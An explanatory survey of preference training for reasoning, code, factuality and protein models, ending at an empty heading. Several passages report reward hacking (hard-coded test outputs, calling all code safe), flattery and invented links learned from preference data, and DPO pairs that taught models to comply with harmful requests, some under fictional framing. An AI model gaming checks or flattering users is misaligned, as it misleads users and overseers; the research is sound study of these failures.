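Suppose a problem asks how long a train journey takes if the train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:15. A model writes 16 solutions, and four give the correct answer, 95 minutes. Each correct solution can be paired with each of the 12 incorrect ones, giving 4 × 12 = 48 possible pairs. In general, $k$ correct solutions out of $N$ give $k(N-k)$ pairs. With 16 samples, the number of pairs peaks at 64, when half the solutions are correct. If none or all of them are correct, there are no pairs, and the problem contributes nothing to DPO training.

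Very hard and very easy problems therefore tend to drop out. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that 16 samples yield no pair is $p^{16} + (1-p)^{16}$. This is 44% when $p$ is 0.05 or 0.95, and 85% when it is 0.01 or 0.99.

In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B Chat in rounds on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. In each round, the current model wrote 30 solutions to each of the roughly 7,500 GSM8K training problems, and a program checked the final answers. They added the dataset's human-written solution to the correct ones so that even the hardest problems had one, and trained on ten pairs per problem. The loss was DPO plus a negative log-likelihood term on the chosen solution, and each round used the previous round's model as its reference.

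| Accuracy of Llama 2 70B Chat | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| Imitating the chosen solutions | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO without the NLL term | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| Round 1 with the NLL term | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |
| Round 2 | 78.0% | 86.2% | 19.9% |
| Round 3 | 81.1% | 86.7% | 20.8% |
| Round 4 | 81.6% | | |

ARC-Challenge is a set of multiple-choice science questions. Plain DPO did worse than imitation on both mathematics tests. On GSM8K, training made the chosen solutions less probable without the NLL term and more probable with it. Lanchantin and colleagues later found no benefit from the term when the policy trained on fresher solutions, so it may have mattered here partly because each round was long.

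New solutions helped more than additional pairs from the old ones. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised GSM8K accuracy to 74.8%, while a second round with new solutions raised it to 78.0%. On ARC, the number of useful pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 and then 5,000, because the model made too few mistakes as it improved. Pang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature in the later rounds to produce more mistakes.

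Only some problems have final answers that are easy to check. Lanchantin and colleagues checked answers with a tool that recognises 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 as the same number. They removed proofs, which a program can't check by matching answers, and synthetic problems, whose reference answers might be wrong. They also removed multiple-choice questions because a model can pick an option without useful reasoning. Even then, about half of the mathematics problems in a batch produced no preference pair.

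### The first wrong step

A label based on the final answer applies to the whole solution. One of the wrong solutions to the train problem might read:

1. From 9:40 to 10:40 is 60 minutes.
2. From 10:40 to 11:15 is 25 minutes.
3. The total is 60 + 25 = 85 minutes.

Only step 2 is wrong. Step 1 is correct, and step 3 adds its two numbers correctly, but DPO lowers the probability of the whole rejected solution. If the chosen and rejected solutions start with identical text, that text cancels out in the margin, but two independent solutions rarely share much of it.

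*Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) connects this to the one-sided labels that make the KL penalty ineffective, since a correct solution is always preferred to an incorrect one. Correct and incorrect solutions often share many tokens, so suppressing the incorrect one without limit can damage the model's overall performance.

Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, compare single steps instead. Their method takes a model and problems with known answers:

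1. **Collect errors.** The model writes numbered solutions, and a program keeps those with a wrong final answer.
2. **Find the first error.** A person or GPT-4 reads each solution until the first wrong step, here the 25 minutes. That step becomes the rejected one.
3. **Continue from the correct part.** The model receives the problem and step 1 and writes several continuations. The method keeps those that reach 95, and takes the next step of one of them, "From 10:40 to 11:15 is 35 minutes", as the chosen step.
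4. **Train.** DPO compares the two steps, with everything before them as part of the prompt.

With $s_{<k}$ for the correct steps before the error, the loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_w \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_w \mid x, s_{<k})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_l \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_l \mid x, s_{<k})}\right)$$

This is the ordinary DPO loss with a longer prompt and shorter answers. It leaves step 1 alone, along with everything after the error.

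| Accuracy on MATH | Qwen2 7B | Qwen2 72B |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 54.8% | 61.7% |
| DPO on 5,000 examples | 55.0% | 62.5% |
| Step-DPO on 5,000 examples | 55.8% | 64.1% |

With 10,000 pairs, Step-DPO brought the 72-billion-parameter model to 64.7% on the MATH test. The test has 5,000 problems, so the advantage over DPO is about 40 problems for the small model and 80 for the large one. The comparison also used plain DPO, without the NLL term that made a large difference for Pang and colleagues.

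The source of the chosen step also mattered. When GPT-4 wrote the correction, the small model reached only 55.1%. Lai and colleagues explain that GPT-4's wording is improbable under the small model, which makes it hard to learn. GPT-4 is therefore more useful here for finding errors than for correcting them. Finding them still requires outside judgment, because the final answer doesn't show which step was wrong. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) extends the idea with a reward for every step of a solution.

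### Right answers from bad reasoning

If a program checks only the final answer, a solution that reaches it by accident can still be labeled as the chosen response. This is common on multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40% of its attempts and otherwise guesses among four options. It gets 40% + 15% = 55% right, and more than a quarter of those correct answers are guesses. Pang and colleagues raised this concern about ARC, although accuracy there still rose.

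Numerical answers are harder to guess, but a solution can still reach one by accident. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) classifies such accidents in solutions from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. One solution finds $x = -5$ instead of 5, but the question asks for $|x|$, so the mistake doesn't affect the answer. Another divides by $x$ without checking that $x$ isn't zero, but still gets the right answer. Some solutions are right because of a numerical coincidence. In the "miracle steps" of the title, the right expression appears after a passage that doesn't lead to it.

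A large share of solutions with correct final answers contain flawed reasoning. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3 32B inspect correct solutions from three models and found such flaws in 20% to 40% of them. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning on final answers. Its accuracy improved steadily, but the flawed share of correct solutions stayed at around 30%. These figures depend on the judge's standards, and many of the judges they tested were too strict, objecting to things like unsimplified fractions.

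Discarding every flawed solution isn't obviously right either. Early in training, a weak model may have few sound solutions, and a flawed one is still closer to the goal than a wrong one. When Ding and colleagues treated flawed solutions as wrong, the model improved more slowly at first but ended up better. Their final method gives a sound solution a reward of 1, a flawed one 0 and a wrong one −1, then compares each reward with the average of its group:

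| Solutions in a group of 16 | Average reward | Flawed solution relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 sound, 2 flawed, 12 wrong | −0.625 | +0.625 |
| 8 sound, 4 flawed, 4 wrong | +0.25 | −0.25 |

Training thus makes flawed solutions more likely while most attempts fail, and less likely once sound solutions outnumber wrong ones. Preference pairs could use the same ranking, with sound solutions preferred to flawed ones and flawed ones to wrong ones.

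A flawed chosen solution probably does less harm in DPO than in imitation, because DPO trains only on the contrast between the chosen and rejected solutions. In *Decomposing the Delta*, even training on pairs with an incorrect final answer chosen over a correct one raised the average score slightly. But if both solutions are badly reasoned and one reaches the correct answer by luck, the model can't learn anything about reasoning from the pair.

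### Programs and their tests

Different programs can correctly solve the same task, so developers check code by running it. The model writes several programs for a task, and developers run each one on inputs with known outputs. They label a program that passes every test as preferred to one that fails.

The tests then define what counts as correct. Suppose the task is to decide whether a year is a leap year, and the tests are 2023, 2024 and 2000:

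| Program | 2023 | 2024 | 2000 | Label | Errors in 400 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 4 | pass | pass | pass | chosen | 3 |
| Divisible by 4 but not by 100 | pass | pass | fail | rejected | 1 |

The correct leap-year rule excludes century years unless they are divisible by 400. The rejected program gets only 2000 wrong, while the chosen one gets 1700, 1800 and 1900 wrong, so the label favors the worse program. If 1900 were added to the tests, both programs would fail, and there would be no preference pair until the model wrote a program with the full rule.

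A few weak tests do the most damage on hard tasks, where most programs are wrong. Suppose 10% of the model's programs are correct, and a wrong program passes any one test 90% of the time, independently of the others:

| Number of tests | Wrong programs that pass all of them | Correct programs among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 13% |
| 20 | 12% | 48% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 96% |

With three tests, seven of every eight programs labeled correct are wrong. Real programs often fail only on rare inputs such as an empty list, so 50 ordinary tests would catch fewer errors than the table suggests. A program can also pass by storing the expected outputs, if the model has seen them. DPO would then make the model more likely to write such programs.

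DPO can fail even when the tests used to label programs are good. Xu and colleagues' Code Llama model collapsed after DPO on correct and incorrect programs that it hadn't written itself.

### The same check as a reward

A program that can label pairs can also supply the reward for reinforcement learning, and most developers of reasoning models now use it that way. The two methods keep different parts of the result. DPO learns that one solution is right and another wrong, but not how often the model succeeds. GRPO compares each solution with its whole group, and in its common form also divides by the group's standard deviation:

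| Correct out of 16 | GRPO advantage of a correct solution | GRPO advantage of a wrong solution | DPO weight on a pair at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.75 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| 4 | +1.68 | −0.56 | 0.5 |
| 12 | +0.56 | −1.68 | 0.5 |
| 0 or 16 | 0 | 0 | no pair |

GRPO strongly reinforces a rare success and strongly discourages a rare failure. DPO gives every pair the same initial weight, however rare the success or failure, unless the developer adds more pairs or weights them differently. However, if the only correct solution was reached by luck, GRPO strongly reinforces that solution too.

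Neither method learns from a group in which every answer is correct, even if some are clearer than others. *G3PO* (2026) addresses this by ranking answers by correctness first and by a preference score second. Adding the two scores instead could place an incorrect answer above a correct one. If correctness has a weight of 0.4 and preference 0.6, an incorrect answer with a perfect preference score gets 0.6, while a correct answer with a preference score of zero gets 0.4. Ranking by correctness first prevents this, and the same rule could order pairs for DPO. *G3PO* also limits every advantage to between −2 and 2, so the only correct answer in a group no longer gets a very large advantage.

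Lanchantin and colleagues combined the two signals more simply. A program checked answers to mathematics problems, and a reward model scored responses to ordinary requests. Training on both kinds of task gave better average results across all tasks than training on either one, and better results on ordinary requests than training on those alone.

In their mathematics experiments, using newly generated solutions mattered more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) likewise lists DPO's inability to explore beyond its dataset as its first limitation.

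Developers probably chose GRPO over online DPO because DPO had lost most of its advantages. DPO had saved them from training a reward model and running a critic, but a program that checks answers replaces the reward model, and GRPO has no critic. Both methods have the model write new solutions at every step, but online DPO must then form pairs, which use only some of those solutions. GRPO also directly optimizes the average reward, which here is the share of problems solved. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher expected reward, and likelihood displacement is one way the loss can fall without the reward rising.

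DPO remains attractive when all the answers and their scores exist in advance. *Pairwise Ranking Outperforms Single-Action RL for Offline Explanation Selection* (2026) describes a small task in which a model selects an explanation in a single step. Every option already has a score, so exploration, the main strength of reinforcement learning, was of no use. DPO could draw up to 80 pairs from each training example, while PPO and GRPO learned from one selection at a time. DPO's results also varied less between random seeds than those of any reinforcement learning method in the study.

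### The cost of the difference

*From SFT to RL* (Li, Yu and Wang, 2026) compared the methods on a harder problem, finding security flaws in C and C++ code. Its dataset pairs each function that has a known vulnerability with the developers' fixed version. The model succeeds only if it identifies the flaw in the vulnerable function and recognises that the fixed version no longer has it.

Vulnerabilities are hard to reproduce automatically, so the check relied on a model's judgment rather than a test. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, used the public description of the flaw and the code that fixed it to judge whether the trained model's analysis had found the same cause. A manual review of 400 of its verdicts found one error. For DPO, the SFT model wrote eight analyses of each function, which were paired using the judge's verdicts.

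| Training of Qwen3 4B | Success on one attempt | Success at least once in eight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 22.2% |
| SFT | 15.0% | 34.6% |
| SFT, then DPO | 16.9% | 40.3% |
| SFT, then GRPO with one verdict per analysis | 18.8% | 42.4% |
| SFT, then GRPO with a detailed scoring guide | 21.1% | 47.0% |

The last row is the study's main result, but its reward contained more information than the DPO pairs, including whether the analysis located the right lines of code. In the fourth row, which is a closer comparison, GRPO leads by about 1.8 points on a single attempt instead of 4.1.

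Training the SFT and preference models took about 16 GPU-hours in total, while GRPO took about 384. DPO could be the better choice for a team with little hardware, because it gained its 2 points with a small fraction of that compute. The methods also benefited from different amounts of SFT. DPO's success rate was 35% higher in relative terms after five passes of SFT than after one. GRPO did 9% worse after five passes than after three, because the model's outputs had become less varied and included fewer correct analyses to learn from.

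The study also shows that a simple check can fail as a reward. When the reward depended only on whether the model correctly called the code vulnerable or safe, GRPO produced a worse model than SFT did. When the reward depended on naming the type of flaw, the model learned to call almost all code safe, because that was much easier to get right than the type of flaw.

Li and colleagues inspected 400 answers from the original Qwen3 4B. The model correctly called the code vulnerable in 138 of them, but named the right type of flaw in only 16, and nine of those 16 gave an unrelated cause. Another eight answers found the real cause but named the wrong type. In all, the model identified the problem correctly in about 15 of the 138 answers. If DPO pairs had been built from the yes-or-no label, roughly nine in ten chosen answers to vulnerable code would have given a wrong explanation.

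### Checking claims of fact

A biography has no final answer, but it does make claims, and most of them are true or false. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used this to make preference pairs only months after DPO appeared. Their model wrote ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people, and six answers to each of 900 questions about medical conditions. GPT-3.5 split every text into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951". Tian and colleagues then scored the claims in two ways:

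- **Against a reference.** A small Llama model, trained for fact-checking, decided whether the relevant Wikipedia article supported each claim. A text's score is the share of its claims with support.
- **By the model's own confidence.** GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and a Llama model answered it 20 times. If 17 answers say the cello, the claim scores 0.85. A text's score is the average over its claims.

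The questions have to be precise. If the question is only "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?", half of a model's answers might be "basketball", which would make its confidence that he plays the cello appear low.

In every pair of texts on the same prompt, the one with the higher score became the chosen answer. Ten biographies give 45 pairs, minus any ties. DPO then trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on these pairs. The table shows the average number of claims in a biography of someone outside the training data:

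| | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, SFT | 13.8 | 12.2 | 57% |
| Llama 1, reference labels | 14.8 | 3.8 | 81% |
| Llama 1, confidence labels | 10.6 | 2.9 | 78% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 19.0 | 6.4 | 75% |
| Llama 2, SFT | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70% |
| Llama 2, reference labels | 17.1 | 2.0 | 90% |
| Llama 2, confidence labels | 11.3 | 2.1 | 85% |

Training on reference labels reduced the error rate by 58% for biographies and 40% for medical answers compared with Llama 2 Chat, Meta's RLHF version of Llama 2. The gains were smaller when Tian and colleagues applied their method to Llama 2 Chat itself. The share of correct claims rose from 75% to 83% for biographies and from 64% to 68% for medical answers.

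Confidence labels worked surprisingly well for a method without any outside source of facts, but they made Llama 1's biographies less detailed, removing almost a quarter of the correct claims. On medical questions, the same model made more correct claims and also more incorrect ones, so accuracy barely changed. Like majority voting, confidence labels can favor a mistake that the model repeats in all 20 answers, because repetition counts as confidence.

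Both scores are averages, which gives the model an incentive to write less. A biography with one true claim scores 1.0, while one with 18 true claims and two false ones scores 0.9 and becomes the rejected answer. Reference labels still increased the number of correct claims over SFT, perhaps because all the training texts were short paragraphs of similar scope. However, the Llama 2 biographies contained two fewer correct claims than those of Llama 2 Chat. GPT-4 rated the Llama 1 texts trained on reference labels as less conversational than those of the SFT model in 31 of 40 cases, and some biographies were no longer in chronological order.

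The evaluation used the same fact-checking procedure as the reference labels, so Tian and colleagues also hired people to check the Llama 1 results against Wikipedia:

| Share of correct claims | SFT | Reference labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, human check | 58% | 85% | 26 points |
| Biographies, automatic check | 67% | 92% | 25 points |
| Medical answers, human check | 66% | 84% | 18 points |
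| Medical answers, automatic check | 53% | 81% | 27 points |

The improvement is real in both cases, although the automatic check overstated it by almost 10 points for medical answers.

Later projects kept the basic design. *FLAME* (2024) also ranked ten biographies per person by their share of supported claims and formed all 45 pairs. But a rejected biography may be mostly true, and DPO lowers the probability of its true sentences along with the false ones. *Mask-DPO* (2025) therefore labels individual sentences so that training can avoid penalizing the true ones in a rejected answer, much as Step-DPO avoids penalizing correct steps. Its evaluation also uses a different fact-checking system from the one that labelled the pairs, in case the model has only learned to score well on the labelling system.

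### Stability measured in the laboratory

In all these cases, people wrote the reference answers, tests or encyclopedia articles, but labels from physical measurements don't require such human-written material. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and a protein language model assigns a probability to each amino acid in a sequence, as a text model does for each token. Some of these models take the three-dimensional shape of a protein's backbone as their prompt and generate a sequence that should fold into it.

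ProteinDPO, which Widatalla and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains such a model for stability, meaning how strongly a protein holds its folded shape. *Steering Generative Models for Protein Design* (2025), a review, describes preference pairs made of two sequences for the same backbone, with the stabilising sequence preferred to the destabilising one. The derivation of DPO applies unchanged. The backbone is $x$, the preferred and dispreferred sequences are $y_w$ and $y_l$, and $Z(x)$ cancels because both sequences share a backbone.

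Measurements have errors, which matter most when two sequences are nearly equal. Suppose a laboratory measures the energy needed to unfold three variants of a protein, each with a standard error of 0.3 kilocalories per mole (the numbers are invented):

| Chosen variant | Rejected variant | Measured difference | Chance that the order is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 68% |
| 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | more than 99.9% |
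| 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | more than 99.9% |

Ordinary DPO gives all three pairs the same weight at the start of training. A developer could drop the first pair or give it a soft label of 0.68, as with an uncertain AI judge. Losses that use ratings would also fit, since a measurement gives the size of the difference as well as its direction.

According to *Boltzmann-Aligned Inverse Folding Model as a Predictor of Mutational Effects* (2024), ProteinDPO can generate stable sequences after training and score the stability of existing ones. The scoring ability follows from the implicit reward. If a mutation raises a sequence's log-ratio, the model predicts a more stable protein, so a laboratory can test the most promising mutations first.

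Computed energies can replace measurements when experiments are too slow. AbDPO, also from 2024, uses them to train a model that designs the structure and sequence of antibodies together, and it produces designs with low energy and strong binding. The mathematics fits unusually well here. In physics, the probability of a state with energy $E$ at temperature $T$ is proportional to $\exp(-E/k_BT)$, where $k_B$ is a constant. With a reward of $-E$, the best policy from DPO's derivation is

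$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(-E(x, y)/\beta\big)$$

so beta takes the place of $k_BT$. A low beta concentrates the designs on the lowest energies, as cooling does for a physical system. DPO aims at exactly this distribution only if the labels reflect the size of the energy gaps, for example as soft labels. If the lower energy simply always wins, the sizes are lost.

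Offline DPO suits laboratory data because it trains on a fixed dataset, and nobody can run an experiment at every training step. The number of possible pairs is a practical problem, however, since 10,000 measured variants of one protein give about 50 million. *g-DPO* (2025) is an attempt to make preference training for protein models scale. Reinforcement learning can also use experimental data, and one project used it to steer a model towards brighter versions of a fluorescent protein while limiting how far the model moved from its original distribution. *Steering Generative Models for Protein Design* finds preference training easier to work with but concludes that it is still unclear which approach performs better, and under which conditions.

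People decide what to measure for these labels, but no one judges the quality of each sequence. A very stable protein may be useless for its purpose, so other projects have used preference training to reduce the fragments that trigger an immune response while keeping the protein's shape. Another risk is that computed energies come from approximate formulas. A model trained to lower the computed energy can find sequences for which the formula is wrong, and only an experiment will reveal the error.

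## Unintended lessons in preference data and how they are found

A check or measurement can rank two answers correctly, but the answers also differ in ways it doesn't cover, and DPO trains on those differences too. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Dolci, the preference data behind the Olmo 3 models. A user complains that nobody ever properly explains what a photon is. The rejected answer gives a short definition and then praises its own accuracy, while the chosen one sets out to explain the idea in physical terms. The label looks right, but the chosen answer also begins by calling the user's concern "profoundly valid", and training makes that kind of flattery more likely along with the better explanation.

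### Why a pair teaches more than its label

Because a DPO update applies to both answers as a whole, its effects on whatever they share largely cancel, and the model learns from all the remaining differences. Bhalla and colleagues express this by splitting the reward in the closed form for the best policy into a sum of scores $s_i$, one for each property of an answer, such as accuracy, politeness or the presence of links:

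$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta} \sum_i s_i(x, y)\Big)$$

The pairs don't show which of these properties the developer wanted to reward. Even a small unwanted reward can matter, because the formula divides it by beta. If a link adds 0.2 to an answer's reward and beta is 0.1, the best policy raises the odds of an answer with a link over an otherwise equal answer without one by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4.

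Human labellers also reward some features by accident, but they read the answers and may notice if hundreds of them share an odd feature. The Dolci set for Olmo 3's Instruct models has 259,922 pairs, and most of the labels come from an AI judge or from the relative strength of the models that wrote the answers. Reading every pair would take more than 4,300 hours at a minute each. If the stronger model answers requests that the weaker one refuses, ranking by strength rewards answering, whether or not the requests are harmful.

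To find out which preference pairs taught a model a behaviour, researchers need the data, the model from just before DPO and a recipe for training it again. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes all three for its Olmo models. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, used them to change one part of the training at a time and compare the results with the official models (Ai2, 2026).

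### Tracing one behaviour to its pairs

After SFT, OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests that it complied with after DPO, but only if the request came with an instruction about format or style. In February 2026, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri traced this change to individual pairs in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. Their method compares activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a text:

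1. **Describe the behaviour.** They collected 150 prompts on which only the DPO model gave a harmful answer, and only with the extra instruction. For each prompt, they ran the answers of both models through the SFT model, averaged its activations over each answer, and subtracted the SFT answer's average from the DPO answer's. The mean of the 150 differences is a vector $b$.
2. **Describe each pair.** For pair $i$, the same calculation gives $d_i = h(y_w) - h(y_l)$, where $h$ is the average activation over an answer.
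3. **Rank the pairs.** The score is the cosine similarity $\frac{\langle b, d_i \rangle}{\lVert b \rVert \lVert d_i \rVert}$. It is close to 1 if the chosen answer differs from the rejected one in the same way as the DPO model's harmful answers differ from the SFT model's refusals.
4. **Edit and retrain.** They changed the highest-ranked pairs and repeated DPO from the SFT model.

To check the vector, Xiao and Aranguri added it to the SFT model's activations as the model generated text. The model began to comply with harmful requests, again only when they came with the extra instruction.

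In the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen answer complied and the rejected one refused. The lowest-ranked pairs had the opposite order, so the dataset taught both lessons. Xiao and Aranguri then retrained the model on edited versions of the 378,000 pairs and tested it on 120 prompts from real conversations:

| Change to the data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
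| Swap the labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs with answers from four of the 20 models that wrote them | 84% |

The retraining results are much stronger evidence than the ranking alone. Removing pairs had no noticeable effect on mathematics or instruction following, while swapping labels slightly lowered the GSM8K score. Both changes made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. Dropping four models is also a crude method. It would discard about 37% of the pairs if all 20 models had contributed equally, and each ranking method that Xiao and Aranguri tried selected a different four.

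They take the success of swapping as a sign that the pairs were mislabelled. But swapping also adds as many as 30,000 examples that favour refusal, which could reduce compliance even if the original labels were defensible. Some of the highest-ranked requests were for crude comedy, and developers disagree about whether a model should refuse those. GPT-4o produced the labels by grading the answers against a rubric, and a refusal probably scores poorly if the rubric rewards following instructions.

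Ranking the whole dataset took about 12 GPU-hours, or $30, compared with about $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for having GPT-5-mini judge the answers. The two more expensive methods worked better when Xiao and Aranguri removed only a few pairs, but the $30 method worked better when they removed 30,000.

### Predicting the lessons before training

Xiao and Aranguri already knew which behaviour to look for. Bhalla and colleagues, also mostly at Goodfire, search the preference data for unintended lessons before DPO begins. Goodfire calls this predictive data debugging.

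The method relies on a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the model's activations using a few active "features" from a set of about 65,000. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as bold text or the phrases of a refusal. The main version of the method takes the SFT model and the preference pairs, and returns a ranked list of likely changes in behaviour:

1. **Read the pairs.** The SFT model processes both answers in every pair, and the autoencoder records how often each feature is active.
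2. **Group the features.** Features that tend to be active together form 814 groups.
3. **Group the pairs.** Pairs whose answers activate similar features form 512 groups. This step ignores which answer was chosen, because using the labels here would build the result into the grouping.
4. **Measure the preference.** For each pair and each group of $n$ features, the score is

$$u = \frac{(\text{features active only in the chosen answer}) - (\text{features active only in the rejected answer})}{n}$$

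5. **Compare with the rest.** The average of $u$ within a group of pairs, minus its average over all other pairs, gives the predicted lesson. The subtraction removes patterns found throughout the dataset, such as longer chosen answers.
6. **Check and read.** Only results with the same sign in both halves of the data remain. A language model describes each group, and a person reads examples from it.

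Suppose a group contains ten features related to refusal. In one preference pair, one feature is active only in the chosen answer, five are active only in the rejected answer, and two are active in both. The score is $(1 - 5)/10 = -0.4$. If similar pairs average −0.3 and the rest of the data averages zero, training on these pairs teaches the model to refuse less on their subject.

A second version groups pairs by what their prompts have in common, and so finds narrower lessons, such as a change in how the model answers physics questions.

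Bhalla and colleagues tested the predictions by training Llama 3.1 8B on Olmo 3's SFT and DPO data and comparing its answers before and after DPO. The main version accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the feature groups changed ($R^2 = 0.9$), and the prompt-based version accounted for 58%. The prompt-based figure is lower partly because a narrow group often contains only about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs.

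An $R^2$ of 0.9 is impressive, but the test was favourable. The prompts came from Dolci itself, and the same features measured both the prediction and the outcome, so both could miss a behaviour that the features describe poorly. The figure also applies only to shifts in features, and the method may not predict benchmark scores as accurately.

### What turned up in Dolci

The prompt-based version pointed to several narrow behaviours, and Bhalla and colleagues wrote 100 test prompts for each. They then tried to prevent the behaviours by removing pairs or changing the loss:

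| Behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B | After SFT | After DPO | After DPO with the best repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to pages that don't exist, in answers on sensitive topics | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Praise for users who ask nonsensical physics questions (1 to 7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |
| Naming a benchmark from its description | 8% | 25% | 23% |
| Typical features of a crude kind of fan fiction (1 to 7) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |

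Links make an answer look authoritative, and a judge that doesn't open them can't tell real ones from invented ones. Ordinary tests miss some changes, such as the physics result. DPO made little difference across 15 general tests of sycophancy (flattery or undue agreement with the user). Sycophancy increased only in physics, where the data contained a cluster of pairs with flattering chosen answers. Few developers would think to test for the fan fiction.

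The repairs were disappointing. Removing 9,732 pairs with links in the chosen answer reduced invented links, but the model still produced almost ten times as many as before DPO. This was the only statistically reliable improvement of the four. Removing the fan-fiction pairs barely helped either. Bhalla and colleagues found a larger collection of similar stories in the SFT data, so the model had already learned to write them before DPO, and other preference pairs may have encouraged it to write them more often.

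Changing one habit can also change others. When the researchers tried to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold text, the model often used fewer tables and emojis too. The closed form sums scores as if properties were independent, and these clearly weren't.

The repairs worked better on a planted behaviour. Bhalla and colleagues changed about 5% of the SFT and DPO data so that the preferred answers mentioned goblins, and goblins then appeared in about half of the model's answers to benchmark questions. All the repairs they tried reduced that share substantially. However, they had built their goblin detector from examples of the behaviour, so this experiment tests the repair more than the search. Results on planted behaviours also call for caution because *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that how easily researchers can detect such a behaviour depends strongly on how they trained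 the model and generated the data.

### Restoring refusals, and what it cost

Both versions of the method can find pairs that teach the model to comply with unsafe requests. Many of these pairs use a fictional setting to justify the request. Bhalla and colleagues confirmed the effect by training four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained three on Dolci and the largest on Tulu 3's preference data, so the problem is not specific to one dataset.

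For the repairs, they first gave every answer a refusal score $s$, based on how closely the SFT model's activations matched a direction associated with refusing. One repair dropped the 5% of pairs in which the rejected answer scored highest relative to the chosen one. The other, reward shaping, kept all the pairs but changed the loss to

$$-\log \sigma\big(m - k\,(s_w - s_l)\big)$$

where $m$ is the usual DPO margin and $k$ sets the strength. RDPO uses ratings in the same way. Suppose $k$ is 2. If the chosen answer complies, the rejected one refuses and their scores differ by 1, the pair starts with a weight of 0.12 instead of 0.50, so the model learns little from it. If the chosen answer is the refusal, the weight is 0.88.

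| | Olmo 3 7B: harmful answers | Harmless requests answered | Benchmark accuracy | Tulu 3 70B: harmful answers | Harmless requests answered | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.0% | 89.6% | 54.1% | 7.4% | 88.4% | 50.7% |
| DPO | 13.2% | 98.0% | 62.9% | 19.7% | 97.6% | 62.3% |
| DPO, 5% of pairs removed | 5.8% | 93.2% | 63.3% | 5.0% | 94.0% | 62.2% |
| DPO with reward shaping | 1.4% | 80.4% | 64.0% | 0.3% | 85.6% | 63.1% |

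On all four models, both repairs kept benchmark accuracy within about a point of ordinary DPO. With reward shaping, however, Olmo 3 7B refused almost a fifth of the harmless requests written to resemble attempts to get around a model's safety training, about twice as many as before DPO. Removing pairs gave that model a better balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Reward shaping can reduce the rate of harmful answers below the SFT level because it also strengthens the pairs that favour refusal. A developer can choose a smaller $k$ to preserve more helpfulness.

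For the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, Bhalla and colleagues tried several settings and reported the best, which makes the repairs look somewhat better than they are. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, they tried only one setting per repair. Reward shaping still cut that model's harmful answers from 14.3% to 3.4%, and the model still answered 96.4% of the harmless requests.

### Values that change together

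DPO's effect on refusals also shows up in a broader study of what a model appears to value. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (2026), Sun, Conmy and Engels followed Olmo 3 7B Instruct through training and found that values related to safety became more prominent during SFT and less prominent during DPO.

They then tried to predict the DPO changes from the data alone. For each value $v$, they found a direction $a_v$ in the model's activations that represents it, and calculated how far the chosen answers lie in that direction compared with the rejected ones:

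$$\text{predicted change in } v \;\propto\; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\langle h(y_{w,i}) - h(y_{l,i}),\; a_v \big\rangle$$

The predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.741 with the measured changes. This statistic compares two rankings and is 1 if they agree completely and around 0 if they are unrelated. If five values have predicted ranks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and actual ranks of 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4, the correlation is 0.8.

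But Sun, Conmy and Engels found that most of the change came from the model refusing less often. A model that refuses less will seem to care less about privacy, legality and many other things at once, so the correlation doesn't represent dozens of separate successful predictions. The method may mostly have detected that the data favoured compliance. That is useful to know before training, but it is much simpler than a forecast of the model's values.

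### Why Olmo 3's own safety score rose

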